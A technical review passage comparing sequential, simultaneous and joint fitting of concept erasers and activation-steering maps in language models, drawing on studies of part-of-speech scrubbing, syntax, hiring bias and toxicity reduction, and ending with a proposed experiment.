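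*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measures how much of a concept remains at the last layer after an edit at an earlier one. It covers 17 concepts, such as negation, urgency and deception, in 29 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, Henry used about 250 sentence pairs, with one sentence expressing the concept and the other not. The concept's direction at a layer is the difference between the two class means. Its separation is the length of that difference divided by the typical spread within a class, so it is zero exactly when the concept is linearly guarded.

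Separation rises and falls with depth, often with more than one peak, and the direction turns considerably within the region around each peak. Henry calls the first layer after such a region the handoff layer. The paper's first version, from May 2026, presented it as an especially good place to intervene, but the August revision withdrew that claim. When Henry compared handoff layers with other layers at matched depth, editing the same number of layers in each condition, the handoff layers did better in only 53% of cases. Edits at later layers suppress a concept more, and Henry suggests this is partly because the model has fewer layers left to rebuild it in. The same caution applies to the upper rows of the recovery matrix and to the peak at layer 11.

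Projecting out the concept's direction at the handoff layer reduced separation by 66.3% on average, leaving about a third of it. Projecting out random directions reduced it by 0.07%. The 66.3% average excludes 21 of the 493 model-concept pairs because the edit did not reduce separation in them. Most of those pairs came from two GPT-2 models, in which the edit often increased separation.

The edit may never have removed some of the surviving third. Henry estimated each direction at the last layer of a region and projected it out one layer later. Where the two layers differed, the estimated direction and the direction at the edited layer had an average cosine of 0.828. Projection multiplies the size of the difference of means by the sine of the angle between these directions, so about 56% of the difference would remain immediately after the edit. The results show that ablation at the handoff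 layer doesn't completely remove a concept, but they don't show how much of the remainder later layers rebuilt.

### Edits at several layers

Even a complete recovery matrix isn't enough to predict what happens when several erasers run together, because it records how well a probe reads the concept but not which directions encode it. In the four-coordinate example, simultaneous fitting fails if the MLP writes Z into coordinate 4 and works if it writes Z into coordinate 1. Both cases give the same recovery matrix, since a probe at layer 2 reads Z perfectly after an erasure at layer 1.

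A researcher could extend the experiment to pairs of layers by erasing at layer i, applying the clean eraser for layer j to the resulting activations, and then training another probe. BERT base has 66 such pairs. Testing them all would still not cover three or more erasers, since the third receives activations that both of the others have changed.

Henry ran a small test of edits at several layers, using the 42 combinations of model and concept, across three models, that had more than one handoff layer. He edited every subset of those layers, with all directions taken from the unedited model. Editing only the shallower layers usually reduced separation at the deepest one, but most of it remained: the average reduction was 25% in Pythia-6.9B, 15% in GPT-2 XL and 40% in Qwen2.5-7B.

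Editing all the handoff layers together suppressed the concept less than editing the best single layer in all 26 cases in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. In Qwen2.5-7B, it suppressed the concept more in 13 of 16 cases. Henry gives two possible reasons for the weaker suppression. The edits might counteract each other, or the upstream edits might shift the activations so that the directions stored for later layers no longer fit. Belrose and colleagues warned about the second problem. Henry proposes a protocol that uses adaptive directions instead of stored ones to distinguish between the two explanations.

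## Experiments that scrub every layer and measure the output

Henry edited only a few layers of each model and scored the edits by how far apart the two classes remained inside the model. In the largest experiment in *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues used the sequential procedure to scrub part of speech from every block of seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text.

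### Part of speech in Pythia and LLaMA

The seven models were four sizes of Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI, and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA. Belrose and colleagues fitted the erasers on 2²² tokens and measured the loss on another 2²². They took the text for Pythia from the validation set of its training corpus, the Pile, and the text for LLaMA from RedPajama, a public replication of Meta's corpus. Using the same kind of text for fitting and evaluation favours the erasers. They tagged parts of speech with the language-processing library spaCy.

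Each eraser acted on a block's input just after normalisation. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with SAL and ran a control that deleted the same number of random directions at every layer.

The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the number of bits an ideal compressor using the model's predictions would need for each byte of text. The unigram baseline predicts every token from its overall frequency and ignores the context.

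| Model | Unedited | Random control | LEACE | SAL | Unigram baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

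A loss of 0.69 means that LLaMA 7B assigns the bytes of the real text a geometric mean probability of about 62%. This falls to 30% after scrubbing with LEACE and to 11% after scrubbing with SAL.

The random control raises the loss by at most 0.09 bits, while LEACE raises it by at least 1.04. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. However, the control matches LEACE only in the number of directions removed, so its effect is bound to be mild in the larger models. Seventeen random directions hold on average only 0.4% of the variance in the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia 6.9B, about a fifth of their share in Pythia 160M. The control also raises the loss less in the larger model, by 0.02 bits instead of 0.09. A control matched in size of edit would have to raise the loss many times more than this one to explain the whole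 gap, so some reliance on part of speech is still the most likely explanation.

It is harder to tell how much the models rely on the erased concept, because three of the four Pythia models do worse after LEACE than the unigram baseline. Lost information alone can't produce a loss that high. A predictor with no access to the context could still output the token frequencies and score 2.66 bits, so at least 0.91 of the 3.57 bits for Pythia 6.9B must come from predictions worse than those frequencies. The model's weights were tuned to normal activations, and scrubbed activations apparently make the later layers confidently wrong. Sequential fitting doesn't prevent this, since it leaves the weights unchanged. Fitting a single temperature to the scrubbed model's output scores would take little compute and show how much of the excess loss comes from overconfidence.

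For the same reason, these results don't show which models depend more on grammar. LEACE raised the loss of LLaMA 7B by 1.04 bits and that of the similarly sized Pythia 6.9B by 2.93. The two families differ in training text, tokeniser and block design, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

The choice of eraser matters about as much as the choice of concept. LEACE and SAL delete the same number of directions per layer, with the same linear guarantee. But SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits, about two and a half times as much as LEACE did, and made all seven models predict worse than the unigram baseline. Belrose and colleagues conclude that they would have overestimated the effect of part of speech if they had used only SAL. LEACE may also overestimate it, though by less, because it minimizes the change to the activations, which may not minimize the disturbance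 to the predictions.

The extra damage may arise because SAL ignores correlations between features, but it may also arise because SAL has no constant term. Without one, SAL deletes whatever part of the average activation lies along the erased directions, which shifts every token.

The paper's main text reports no run with simultaneously fitted erasers, so its warning about them rests only on argument there. The loss alone could not have shown whether the warning is right, because a lower loss under simultaneous fitting might mean only that the edits did less harm.

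### Syntax in small translation and parsing models

Belrose and colleagues wanted to see scrubbing tried on much narrower concepts, with behavioural measures that could show whether it changes a model as expected. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) came close to this in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They asked whether models that can understand new combinations of familiar words and structures, an ability called compositional generalisation, do so by using syntax.

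They trained small transformers from scratch, with three encoder and three decoder layers, on 80,000 artificial sentences. One set of models translated English into Japanese, and another turned English into logical forms (semantic parsing). In the training sentences, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table." In the generalisation tests, such phrases modified indirect objects or subjects, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup."

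Kumon and Yanaka also searched each trained model for a subnetwork that generalised better. They used one part of the generalisation set to learn which weights to switch off, and measured accuracy on the other part. An output counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

| Task | New position of the phrase | Whole model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
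| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Parsing | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Parsing | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

They then used LEACE to scrub syntax from the models and the subnetworks, fitting the erasers sequentially on 9,000 labelled sentences. The two concepts were constituency (where phrases begin and end) and dependency (the grammatical relation each word has to another). They also made narrower versions, in which only the words involved in one construction had labels. The labels belong to English input words, which suggests the erasers acted in the encoder.

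Removing all constituency information reduced the subnetworks' accuracy on the new structures to almost zero. Removing all dependency information had the same effect on parsing but not on translation. For phrases attached to indirect objects, erasing only the constituency labels of that construction hurt the subnetwork much less than erasing all constituency information. Kumon and Yanaka argue that this narrower edit should have reduced accuracy to zero if the subnetwork had solved the task by applying syntactic rules. They conclude that it relies partly on syntax and partly on a non-compositional solution.

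Measurements taken during training are consistent with this account. In translation, accuracy after scrubbing was mostly stable from epoch 200, while the unscrubbed subnetwork's accuracy kept rising until epoch 500, so the non-compositional part seems to have developed first. When the researchers added training sentences with relative clauses on indirect objects, which partly indicate the missing structure, whole-model accuracy rose by about 40%. Accuracy rose only slightly when the syntax of that construction was erased, so most of the gain depended on the erased features.

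Erasing the constituency of phrases attached to *direct objects* made the subnetwork considerably more accurate on phrases attached to subjects, especially in parsing. Kumon and Yanaka infer that it had overfitted to the only position where these phrases appeared in training. General damage to the activations is unlikely to improve performance on a demanding test, so here scrubbing does appear to have removed something specific.

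The study's other checks are weaker. To test for collateral damage, the researchers trained a linear classifier to translate single content words from the encoder's output. For the whole model, it translated all the content words correctly in 90.1% of sentences before scrubbing, 88.8% after they removed constituency, and 90.0% after they removed dependency. For the subnetwork selected on subject phrases, removing constituency lowered the figure more, from 88.0% to 81.2%. Word meaning largely survived in the encoder. But a new classifier can adapt to changed activations and the frozen decoder can't, so part of the fall in task accuracy could still be due to the decoder receiving unfamiliar input. A random control would have helped to measure that part.

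Kumon and Yanaka also trained linear probes on the encoder's final layer after scrubbing. In nearly every setting, the probes labelled no test sentence entirely correctly. They conclude that scrubbing worked and that nonlinearly encoded syntax is negligible, but the scores don't establish either claim. A probe that labels 60% of words correctly would get a ten-word sentence entirely right only about 0.6% of the time if its errors were independent, so a score of zero is compatible with much information surviving. A linear probe also can't detect what is encoded nonlinearly. In one of the two exceptions, where all dependencies had been scrubbed, probes labelled up to 9.7% of sentences perfectly. A constant guess would almost never do that, because the words of a sentence have different relations. Some dependency information was evidently still readable, which makes it less certain that the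 translation subnetwork worked without it.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Several recent studies edit a concept at many layers, using directions computed from clean activations, and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. Karvonen and Marks (2025) provide the clearest case, a mitigation for hiring bias, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models real résumés and asked whether to invite the candidate for an interview. Versions of the same résumé differed only in a name and pronoun that signalled race and gender, and they measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups.

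Instructions not to discriminate kept the bias small in simple prompts but stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. For example, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

To fit their edit, Karvonen and Marks ran a separate set of synthetic decision prompts through the model. At each layer they averaged the activations over all tokens for each group, took the difference between the group means, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a unit vector u. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. During use, the model replaces every activation v, at every token and every layer, with

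v′ = v − (u·v − b)u,

subtracting one such term for race and another for gender. Their procedure has no step that recomputes the activations with the earlier edits on. It is simultaneous fitting, although of a simpler edit than LEACE.

The edit usually brought the gaps below 1 percentage point, and always below 2.5, in the four open models. It also reduced bias when the résumé gave no name and the only hint of race was a college affiliation, such as Morehouse, a historically Black college. Since the directions came from explicit signals in a different dataset, this is good evidence that they capture something the models use generally.

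The side effects varied by model. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In early trials, deleting the directions without using a midpoint b had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. SAL also lacks a constant term, so this omission is a plausible cause of some of its damage to Pythia and LLaMA.

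In the realistic setting, the edit also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias can't explain this whole increase, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups moves the average by at most 6 points if the new common rate lies between the old ones. An equally large gender gap could add another 6. The observed change was 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient.

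A gap near zero does not rule out individual unfairness either. If changing the name flips ten decisions one way and ten the other, the interview rates are still equal. Counting the flipped decisions after the edit would be a stricter test.

### Why an edit fitted on clean activations can be enough

This method's success is surprising at first, because the edit doesn't produce linear guardedness even at a single site in an otherwise unedited model. Suppose the difference between the group means is (1, 1) and the standard deviations of the two coordinates are 1 and 3. Then u is proportional to (1, ⅓), and the edit leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.6), which is 45% as long as the original. A new linear probe could use this difference to help tell the groups apart. In a real model, the size of the remaining difference depends on how unequal the standard deviations are.

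What the edit does guarantee is simpler. For a single attribute,

u·v′ = u·v − (u·v − b) = b.

Every activation ends up at the same position along u, even if upstream edits have changed it beyond anything in the fitting data. (With two attributes, this holds exactly only if their directions are at right angles.) LEACE likewise makes a least-squares probe fitted before erasure give the same output for every activation, so such a probe is a poor test of erasure. The same effect is useful, however, if the model's later layers read the attribute much as that probe does.

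Race in a résumé is also easier to erase than part of speech. Race has two values in this experiment, so each layer has one direction to fix instead of about 17. All the tokens share the same label, so attention has no different labels to bring back from neighbouring tokens. The model can still infer race again from the name at any layer, but the next edit resets the component along its own u.

These results don't prove that the edited models no longer represent race, and Karvonen and Marks don't claim this. Their stated aim was to neutralise race's influence on decisions without necessarily erasing its representation, and they report no new probes on the edited activations. The low remaining bias therefore has two possible explanations. The directions may have changed little when the upstream edits were applied, or they may have changed without the remaining information about race affecting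 the decision. The second is worth taking seriously because Henry found that edits with stored directions often left a concept well separated inside the model. There is also no sequential run, so we don't know whether refitting would remove the last one or two points of bias.

Simultaneous fitting is thus a reasonable choice for stopping a particular decision from depending on an attribute, when one can vary the attribute and watch the decision directly. Showing that the concept is absent requires other evidence.

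*When Less Language is More* (2025) computes a mean activation for each language at every layer of a multilingual model, derives a language-specific subspace from these means, and projects it out during inference to improve reasoning across languages. As described, the method relies on statistics from the unedited model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines subspaces built from language means and from pairs of translations, and finds that a linear probe can still identify the language after projection. It is unclear whether the estimated subspaces were incomplete from the start or became outdated once the model was edited.

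The behavioural gains were also ambiguous, because the edit that seemed to help reasoning most made the model stop answering in the language the user had requested. Switching the language of the prompt reproduced the pattern, and an explicit instruction could reverse it. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that the model may have moved to a language in which it performs better on these problems, so a better score does not show that its reasoning had become independent of language.

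## Direct comparisons of sequential, simultaneous and joint fitting

Each experiment so far fitted its edits in only one way, so none measures how much the choice matters. The main text of *LEACE* reports only sequential runs. A limited search of arXiv found no other study that fits concept erasers both sequentially and simultaneously on the same model and compares the results, so the case for sequential erasure rests on theory.

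The closest measurements come from activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. To make a model less toxic, for example, they move its activations from values typical of toxic text towards values typical of harmless text. Steering at several layers has the same problem as erasing at several layers.

### Activation Transport

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, introduced a steering method called Activation Transport (AcT). It starts from a source set of sentences, such as toxic comments, and a target set, such as non-toxic ones. The method runs both sets through the model and averages the activations over the tokens of each sentence. Every coordinate at every layer then has a list of source values a and a list of target values b. The main version,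 Linear-AcT, fits a separate map to each coordinate:

T(a) = ωa + β.

To fit the map, it sorts both lists, pairs the smallest source value with the smallest target value and so on, and minimises the squared differences. If ã and b̃ are the sorted values minus their means m_a and m_b, the solution is

ω = Σãb̃ / Σã², β = m_b − ωm_a.

(The paper prints b̃² in the denominator, which does not minimise the stated error.) With source values 0, 2 and 4 and target values 5, 6 and 7, this gives ω = 0.5 and β = 5, which maps the source exactly onto the target. A simpler version, Mean-AcT, fixes ω at 1 and only adds the difference of means. Here it adds 4, giving 4, 6 and 8, so the mean matches the target's but the spread is too wide. A strength setting λ between 0 and 1 blends the original value with the mapped one.

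Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps sequentially, which they call causal estimation. They say this takes about twice as much computation as simultaneous fitting.

Their Appendix C compares sequential ("seq." in the table) and simultaneous ("sim.") fitting. The researchers gave each model 1,000 sentence beginnings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset known to provoke toxic continuations. They measured the share of toxic continuations in two ways, with a trained classifier and with a second language model as judge. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model predicts the text less well. The ± figures in the table show the spread between runs.

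| Model, site and map | Classifier, sim. | Classifier, seq. | Judge, sim. | Judge, seq. | Perplexity, sim. | Perplexity, seq. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, attention, Mean-AcT | 1.12% ± 0.35 | 1.06% ± 0.17 | 5.60% ± 1.01 | 5.14% ± 0.50 | 13.90 | 14.08 |
| Gemma2-2B, attention, Linear-AcT | 0.97% ± 0.39 | 0.90% ± 0.33 | 5.75% ± 0.90 | 5.06% ± 0.63 | 14.04 | 14.21 |
| Gemma2-2B, normalisation, Mean-AcT | 0.62% ± 0.05 | 0.54% ± 0.44 | 4.47% ± 0.65 | 4.10% ± 0.41 | 14.11 | 14.21 |
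| Gemma2-2B, normalisation, Linear-AcT | 0.65% ± 0.17 | 0.56% ± 0.21 | 4.40% ± 0.39 | 4.14% ± 0.55 | 14.54 | 14.79 |
| Llama3-8B, attention, Mean-AcT | 1.40% ± 0.29 | 1.38% ± 0.17 | 6.73% ± 1.13 | 5.60% ± 0.34 | 9.35 | 9.56 |
| Llama3-8B, attention, Linear-AcT | 1.38% ± 0.24 | 1.35% ± 0.39 | 6.55% ± 0.75 | 6.68% ± 0.81 | 9.38 | 9.56 |

The classifier marked 4.08% of Gemma's unsteered continuations as toxic and 5.80% of Llama's. The judge marked 13.25% of Gemma's and 15.00% of Llama's as toxic. Perplexity without steering was 13.98 for Gemma and 9.06 for Llama.

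Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that sequential fitting reduces toxicity more. It does better in all six rows on the classifier, but by at most 0.09 percentage points, which is less than one continuation in 1,000. On the judge's scores, the differences are bigger and sequential fitting does better in five of the six rows, though no difference exceeds the larger of the two spreads. The consistent direction suggests a real effect, but it is weaker evidence than six independent tests because the rows share models and prompts.

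The effect is also small. Simultaneous fitting achieved at least 97% of sequential fitting's reduction on the classifier and at least 88% on the judge.

Sequential fitting also raised Wikipedia perplexity more than simultaneous fitting in every row, by 0.10 to 0.25. The sequential maps may remove slightly more toxicity only because they change the model more. In the fourth row, they were also applied at a higher strength, 1.0 compared with 0.9 for the simultaneous maps. Plotting toxicity against perplexity over a range of strengths would show whether sequential fitting removes more toxicity for the same increase in perplexity.

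### A second group's comparison

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, repeated the comparison on the same two models, averaging over ten runs.

| Model and map | Classifier, sim. | Classifier, seq. | Judge, sim. | Judge, seq. | Perplexity, sim. | Perplexity, seq. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT | 1.12% ± 0.23 | 0.68% ± 0.21 | 5.20% ± 0.42 | 3.23% ± 0.44 | 14.53 | 14.92 |
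| Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT | 0.95% ± 0.36 | 1.00% ± 0.27 | 5.37% ± 0.80 | 4.13% ± 0.89 | 14.75 | 14.98 |
| Llama3-8B, Mean-AcT | 1.78% ± 0.33 | 1.21% ± 0.41 | 6.56% ± 0.54 | 5.09% ± 0.64 | 9.36 | 9.83 |
| Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT | 1.87% ± 0.39 | 1.68% ± 0.48 | 6.55% ± 0.21 | 6.47% ± 0.38 | 9.35 | 9.48 |

For Mean-AcT, sequential fitting now has a clear advantage, and the gap in the judge's scores is more than twice the spread in both models. For Linear-AcT, the results are mixed. MMLU accuracy differed by less than 0.2 points between the orders, but sequential fitting again raised perplexity every time.

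The larger effect for Mean-AcT may come from a difference in what each group recomputed. As printed, the definition in the Activation Transport paper applies the maps already fitted to both the source and the target sentences before the next fit. Adding the same vector to both sets leaves the difference between their means unchanged, so sequential and simultaneous fitting produce the same shift until a nonlinear layer alters that difference. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that edits only the source sentences and compares them with targets from the unedited model. After the first shift the means agree, so the next layer's shift corrects only the difference that has arisen since. Other differences between the two setups could also explain the larger effect.

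Sequential fitting removes the mismatch only if the researcher works from the first layer to the last. *TopoSteer* (2026), a method for choosing which layers to steer, defines a sequential version that recomputes its vectors after every edit but adds layers in order of score. A later round can therefore edit a layer upstream of one already edited, which leaves the downstream layer's vector out of date.

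### LinEAS and joint fitting

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, fit the maps at all layers together. Their method, LinEAS, uses maps of the same form as Linear-AcT. Let ξₗ be the source activations at layer ℓ with every map on, and ηₗ the target activations in the unedited model. The method minimises

C = Σₗ Δ(ξₗ, ηₗ), where Δ(U, V) = (1/n) Σⱼ ‖sort(Uⱼ) − sort(Vⱼ)‖².

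Here n is the number of sentences in each set and j runs over the coordinates. Δ is the same squared distance between sorted lists that Linear-AcT uses, but LinEAS sums it over all layers and minimises the total by gradient descent. Gradient descent therefore adjusts each map according to its effect on its own layer and every later one.

According to Rodríguez and colleagues, sequential fitting only partly solves the problem, because it still optimises each map for its own layer. They blame this for poor results on new prompts. Sequential LEACE also optimises each eraser for its own layer. A joint objective also allows a penalty on the number of edited activations. On Qwen-7B, editing about 1% of the activations preserved the reduction in toxicity and did less damage to perplexity and MMLU.

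The main experiments used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences for fitting. Linear-AcT ran with its default settings, which presumably means sequential fitting. Both methods edited the same sites. The table gives the share of toxic continuations on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a harder set of 2,546 prompts.

| Model | Unedited | Attention output, Linear-AcT | Attention output, LinEAS | Normalisation layers, Linear-AcT | Normalisation layers, LinEAS |
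|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 13.4% | 7.8% | 8.8% | 7.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6% | 11.1% | 8.5% | 24.3% | 12.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1% | 13.9% | 12.0% | 25.5% | 12.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2% | 16.0% | 13.6% | 20.6% | 15.4% |

LinEAS did better in seven of the eight comparisons. At the normalisation layers, Linear-AcT made two of the models more toxic than they were without steering. On Qwen-7B's attention outputs, LinEAS did better but had a higher (worse) perplexity than Linear-AcT, 12.5 compared with 10.8.

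With 1,024 sentences in each set, and each method applied at its preferred site, most of the advantage disappeared. LinEAS remained ahead on Gemma2-2B (3.5% against 6.1%), but Linear-AcT was slightly ahead on the other three models. The caption to these results says that LinEAS beats all other methods on TET by a large margin, which the figures don't support. The pattern fits the argument that layer-by-layer fitting generalises poorly from few examples. It also suggests that a larger sample can make up for much of what joint fitting adds.

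The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of joint fitting, because Linear-AcT uses a closed-form solution while LinEAS takes 1,000 gradient steps. Training each layer's map by gradient descent on that layer's own loss would show how much of the difference comes from the shared objective.

LinEAS took 564 seconds to fit on the small sample, about 35 times as long as Linear-AcT's 16 seconds. For some methods, even sequential fitting takes too much computation. *AI Engram* (2026) estimates how a concept changes a model's weights and edits every linear layer of a one-billion-parameter model. It rejects sequential fitting because that would require backpropagation through all of these layers for each concept. This objection does not apply to sequential LEACE, which needs no backpropagation.

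Another LinEAS experiment shows that edits can work well alone but badly together, even when each was fitted jointly across layers. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted separate sets of maps for concepts such as "fishing" and "elephant", then applied two sets at once as Gemma2-2B continued "Once upon a time". Applied alone, Linear-AcT's maps produced their concept 82% of the time and LinEAS's 73%. When two sets were applied together, both concepts appeared in only 1.3% of continuations with Linear-AcT and 16% with LinEAS, or 19% when LinEAS included a penalty that favoured sparse edits. Both methods had fitted each concept's maps without the other concept's maps applied. Erasing two concepts with separately fitted erasers carries a similar risk.

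### Steering as a feedback problem

Nguyen and colleagues made their comparison while developing a method that treats the layers of a model like moments in time. Let e(k) be the difference between the target and source means at layer k, and u(k) the vector added to the source activations there. They derive

e(k+1) = A(k)(e(k) − u(k)) + w(k),

where A(k) is the layer's average linear response to a small change in its input, and w(k) collects everything this approximation leaves out. Mean-AcT with sequential fitting at full strength sets u(k) = e(k). The difference is then zero immediately after each edit, but w(k) creates a new one by the next layer. They prove that steering in proportion to the current error leaves a lasting error if w(k) settles at a nonzero value.

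In the four-coordinate example, the label that the MLP writes into coordinate 4 corresponds to w(k). A sequentially fitted eraser deletes this label, so the theorem is compatible with exact linear erasure at every site.

To counter the lasting error, Nguyen and colleagues add two terms, one for the sum of the errors at earlier layers and one for the latest change in the error. In their toxicity experiments, the classifier's toxicity figure with these terms was 0.51% on Gemma2-2B and 0.72% on Llama3-8B, compared with 0.68% and 1.21% for sequential Mean-AcT. Both steering rules were fitted sequentially, so the comparison provides no evidence about the order of fitting.

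Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that those steering vectors are computed in advance and so don't respond to the text the model is processing. Their own method measures each activation z as the model runs and adds

(β* − vᵀz)Kv,

where v is the concept direction, β* is the desired value of vᵀz, and the matrix K takes account of how later layers will respond. It lowered toxicity on Gemma-2-2B from 4.16% to 0.18%, while the perplexity of the generated text rose from 8.95 to 12.26. They don't compare fitting orders either.

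LEACE already has feedback of this kind, because the distance it moves an activation depends on the activation. But its set of directions is fixed, and the second eraser in the four-coordinate example fails because it deletes the wrong direction. The direction v in the method of Skifstad and colleagues also comes from the unedited model. Adjusting the size of an edit during inference therefore does not replace refitting its direction.

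One of the cases in which simultaneous erasure works requires affine layers, and measurements by Skifstad and colleagues bear on this case. They compared how individual layers of Gemma-2-2B respond to small changes under different prompts. Across unrelated prompts, the strongest directions of response had a similarity of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, in early and late layers, and less in the middle layers. The layers are closer to affine than their design requires. But the measurements cover only the last token and the strongest directions, and even a weak nonlinear response can make an erased concept readable again.

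### How far the steering results apply to erasure

The steering experiments confirm that upstream edits can make later ones less suitable, and that refitting often helps. They say little about whether a concept survives, because steering maps don't remove one. If D is the diagonal matrix of a layer's slopes ω, then

Cov(Dx + β, Z) = D · Cov(x, Z).

The concept is still linearly readable unless the slopes are zero on every coordinate that covaries with the label. Mean-AcT has slopes of 1, so if it shifts every activation, a probe can distinguish toxic from harmless text exactly as well as before. A steered model could stop producing toxic text and still contain a perfect representation of toxicity.

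Outdated edits also fail differently in steering and erasure. If an earlier edit has already shifted the stream by the full difference of means, shifting it again at a later layer overshoots, whereas deleting the same direction a second time changes nothing. A steering experiment in which the orders differ mainly in the size of the shift therefore wouldn't predict the result for erasure.

Erasure also has a stricter standard of success than toxicity reduction. Achieving 97% of the possible reduction in toxicity is a good result, but an eraser that removes 97% of the difference between two class means may leave the concept perfectly readable.

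Finally, toxicity in these experiments is a single binary label for a whole sentence, which makes it more like race in a résumé than like part of speech. The small gap between the orders in Appendix C is consistent with Karvonen and Marks's finding that edits fitted on clean activations nearly eliminated hiring bias, but it gives less reason to expect simultaneous fitting to be adequate for part of speech.

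### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would fit erasers sequentially, simultaneously and jointly, and hold everything else constant. Pythia 160M would be a practical model, since it has only 12 blocks and Belrose and colleagues have already scrubbed part of speech from it. Each method would use the same text, the same sites and 17 directions per site. Repeating the experiment with a binary concept that has the same value for every token in a text would show whether the result depends on the kind of label.

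Two of the methods exist already: LEACE fitted on clean activations, and Algorithm 1. Joint fitting needs a new design if it is to provide the same guarantee. For a concept with two values, let σ̃ be the cross-covariance at a site with all upstream erasers on. Every matrix of the form

P = I − σ̃vᵀ / (vᵀσ̃)

satisfies Pσ̃ = 0, whatever vector v one chooses, as long as vᵀσ̃ is not zero. LEACE picks the v that makes the smallest edit at that site. A joint method could choose the vectors at all sites together to minimise the total edit, recomputing σ̃ whenever an upstream eraser changes. Since every eraser has to remove whatever concept signal reaches it, the total falls when earlier edits keep later layers from writing the concept again. Asking the optimiser to preserve the model's predictions instead would be risky, because it could do so by hiding the concept in a nonlinear form.

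A variant of the joint method could distribute a fixed total number of directions among the layers. In the four-coordinate example, it could use both directions at the first site, to erase coordinates 1 and 3, and none at the second.

The comparison would first measure the cross-covariance after each eraser on unseen text, which requires no training. It would then train new linear and nonlinear probes at every site and at the unedited places in between, and run the tests of the model's output. Adding the erasers one by one, starting with the first, would show whether the leak grows with the number of upstream edits. Another run would keep the simultaneously fitted directions but recompute each constant b on scrubbed activations, so any improvement in the output would come from correcting the average activation.

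The experiment should measure side effects at several depths, because measuring only at the end can miss much of the initial damage. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, erasing spatial extent lowered a probe's score for redshift, a different property, by 0.105 after the first block but by only 0.054 at the end of the encoder, where a control edit lowered it by 0.011.

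The differences between fitting orders may be small, as they were in the steering experiments. The researchers should therefore repeat the fits on several samples and compare the methods on the same unseen texts. If new linear probes beat a constant guess after simultaneous fitting but not after sequential fitting, the warning in *LEACE* is correct for that model and concept. If the probes fail after both, refitting was unnecessary there. If they succeed after both, the sample was probably too small or the unseen text too different from it.
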